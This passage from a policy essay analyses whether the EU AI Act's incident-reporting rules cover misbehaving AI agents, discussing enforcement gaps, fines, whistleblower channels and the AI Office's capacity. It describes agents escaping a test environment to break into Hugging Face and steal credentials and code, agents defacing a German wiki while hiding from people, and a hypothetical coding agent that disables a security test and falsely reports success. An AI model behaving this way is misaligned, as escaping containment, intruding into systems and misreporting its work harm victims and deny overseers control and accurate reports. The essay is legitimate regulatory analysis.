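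The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Regnier gave AFP a similar explanation.

The Commission's reading makes practical sense because a company whose servers are broken into suffers the same damage whether the agent was working for a customer or taking a test. But it also makes the duty to report depend on how a test ends. If two developers ran the same badly sealed evaluation, only the one whose agent escaped and hit a European target would have anything to report. Punto Informatico expects the first legal disputes to be over this interpretation, and a court may not accept it.

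In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between the two, holding that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026), writing for a company that sells compliance training, doubts that the Act required even a report that OpenAI sent.

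### Three events under the definition

**An intrusion during internal testing.** The Hugging Face case is easier to classify than the next one may be, for three reasons. The agents broke into the production systems of a company that matters to the European market. They took credentials and private code, which is close to the Code's example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Some of them ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so an exemption for models not yet on the market would not clearly cover the whole event.

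The answer may change without those features. The lawyers' objection would be strongest if every agent had run on an unreleased model. If the victim had no connection to Europe, the incident might not be reportable even under the Commission's broad reading. For example, the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal had no obvious effect on the EU market. Whether the same conduct by a model with the same flaws is reportable could therefore depend on whose server the agent happened to reach.

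The spam-like use of DseWiki has a clear connection to Europe because the site is German, but it is very unlikely to count as serious harm under the draft guidance on Article 73. Taylor Wessing reports that the guidance judges damage to property partly by how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. DseWiki is a quiet wiki, and a moderator can delete the pages. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also places the wiki case below the Act's threshold.

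OpenAI's report therefore looks like a sensible precaution, and the Commission can't count on receiving a report next time. A developer that finds similar activity before any journalist does could decide, with a respectable legal argument, that it doesn't have to report it.

Suppose a customer's coding agent can't make a security test pass, so it disables the test and reports success. The customer ships the program and nothing goes wrong. The exemption for testing is irrelevant because the model is on the market and in use. But without injury, disruption or property damage, the developer has nothing to report under Article 55, even if it later finds a transcript showing that the agent disabled the test deliberately.

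If a thief takes advantage of the missing check to steal from the customer a year later, the agent's act has "indirectly" led to harm and might become a serious incident. The provider would then have to reconstruct the chain of events, but under the 30-day retention rules described earlier, it may have deleted the transcript eleven months before.

### What a harm threshold leaves out

The most revealing misbehavior often does no damage, so the Act's definition excludes it. The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how many acts could go unreported. Suppose that 1 percent of misaligned acts cause a listed harm, and that providers notice and report every one of those. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is optimistic. Each misaligned act then has a 0.01 chance of reaching the AI Office, and a year without any reports would be compatible with up to 3/0.01, or 300, such acts.

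The template covers near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that the provider is already reporting. A provider with a thousand near misses and no serious incident would have no reason to fill in that part. Regulators could learn the most from these cases before anyone is hurt, so a regular report on near misses alone would probably be more useful than a lower threshold for individual reports.

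Minor acts can also add up to harm. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one occurrence. They mention pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, although none had malfunctioned or been told to coordinate. The wiki edits were similar, in that each was trivial and only the total was a nuisance. The Code of Practice lets a provider group similar incidents into one report, but grouping minor incidents doesn't make them count as a serious one.

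Reporting can also fail at the customer. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system must tell the provider immediately when it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it may not recognize the risk. An office whose agent sends a wrong payment will probably treat it as a software error and correct it without telling the provider. If the agent isn't a high-risk system, this duty doesn't apply. The model's developer may then never learn of the problem, particularly if the customer has zero data retention.

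Even a perfect report to the AI Office would not inform the public. The Commission did not confirm that it had a report on the wiki until after the researchers had published, and it did not disclose the date. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators, a list that does not include mandatory reports. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident, so the developer's explanation may be the only detailed one the regulator gets.

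The Commission could publish the number of reports it receives and how long each took to arrive without revealing any flaw that attackers could use. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, November 30, 2026) says that companies still decide how, when and what to report. That overstates their discretion under EU law, because signatories of the Code have deadlines and a template, but companies do make the first decision about whether an event counts as a serious incident.

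### What the AI Office can do without a report

The Act gives the Commission several ways to learn about incidents that a provider has not reported. The AI Office first used one of them on August 29, when it sent formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48 describes the 30 as answering questions about safety and security, which seems to merge the two sets. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that have had to explain their safety monitoring is not public.

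In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the retelling of the report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Such requests are binding, and a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

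Constantin could not independently verify the investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in Dublin on October 14 that the AI Office had sent requests, but she named no companies. Such requests come before formal proceedings, so "investigation" may overstate how far the case had advanced.

If a developer's answers to requests for information are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. But it may have trouble getting access. AFP reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An evaluation also shows only what a model can do in the evaluators' tests, so requests for information are more useful for finding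 out what a developer's agents did in past incidents.

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine.

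The wording of Article 55 may also help, because it requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. Signatories of the Code must set up processes and staff for this over the model's whole life. A developer that misses an incident because it never looked could therefore be in breach, which is less clear under SB 53. But keeping track of serious incidents is narrower than searching transcripts for every kind of misbehavior, and the AI Office would first need reason to suspect that a developer had missed an incident.

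That reason could come from an employee. The AI Office runs an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The tool is open to more people than California's special whistleblower protection covers. Somebody who had seen the message board in May and thought managers were ignoring it could have used a channel like this.

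People outside the industry have fewer options. The Commission's general complaints tool excludes the obligations for general-purpose models, so the operator of DseWiki could not use it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report an incident. A separate channel covers incident reporting, but only companies that build their own systems on someone else's model can use it. The owner of a damaged website, who may be the only person with evidence, would have to write to the AI Office informally, with no guarantee of a reply.

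The AI Office also has limited capacity to search for incidents itself. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies across the world. Anthropic's wider search alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. If each of the 38 read 100 transcripts every working day, they would need almost ten years to read them all. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, said after the wiki affair that the Office needs staff and resources to match the growing capacity of these systems, according to Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*. More staff would let the Office question developers more closely and check their monitoring, but developers would still have to do nearly all the searching.
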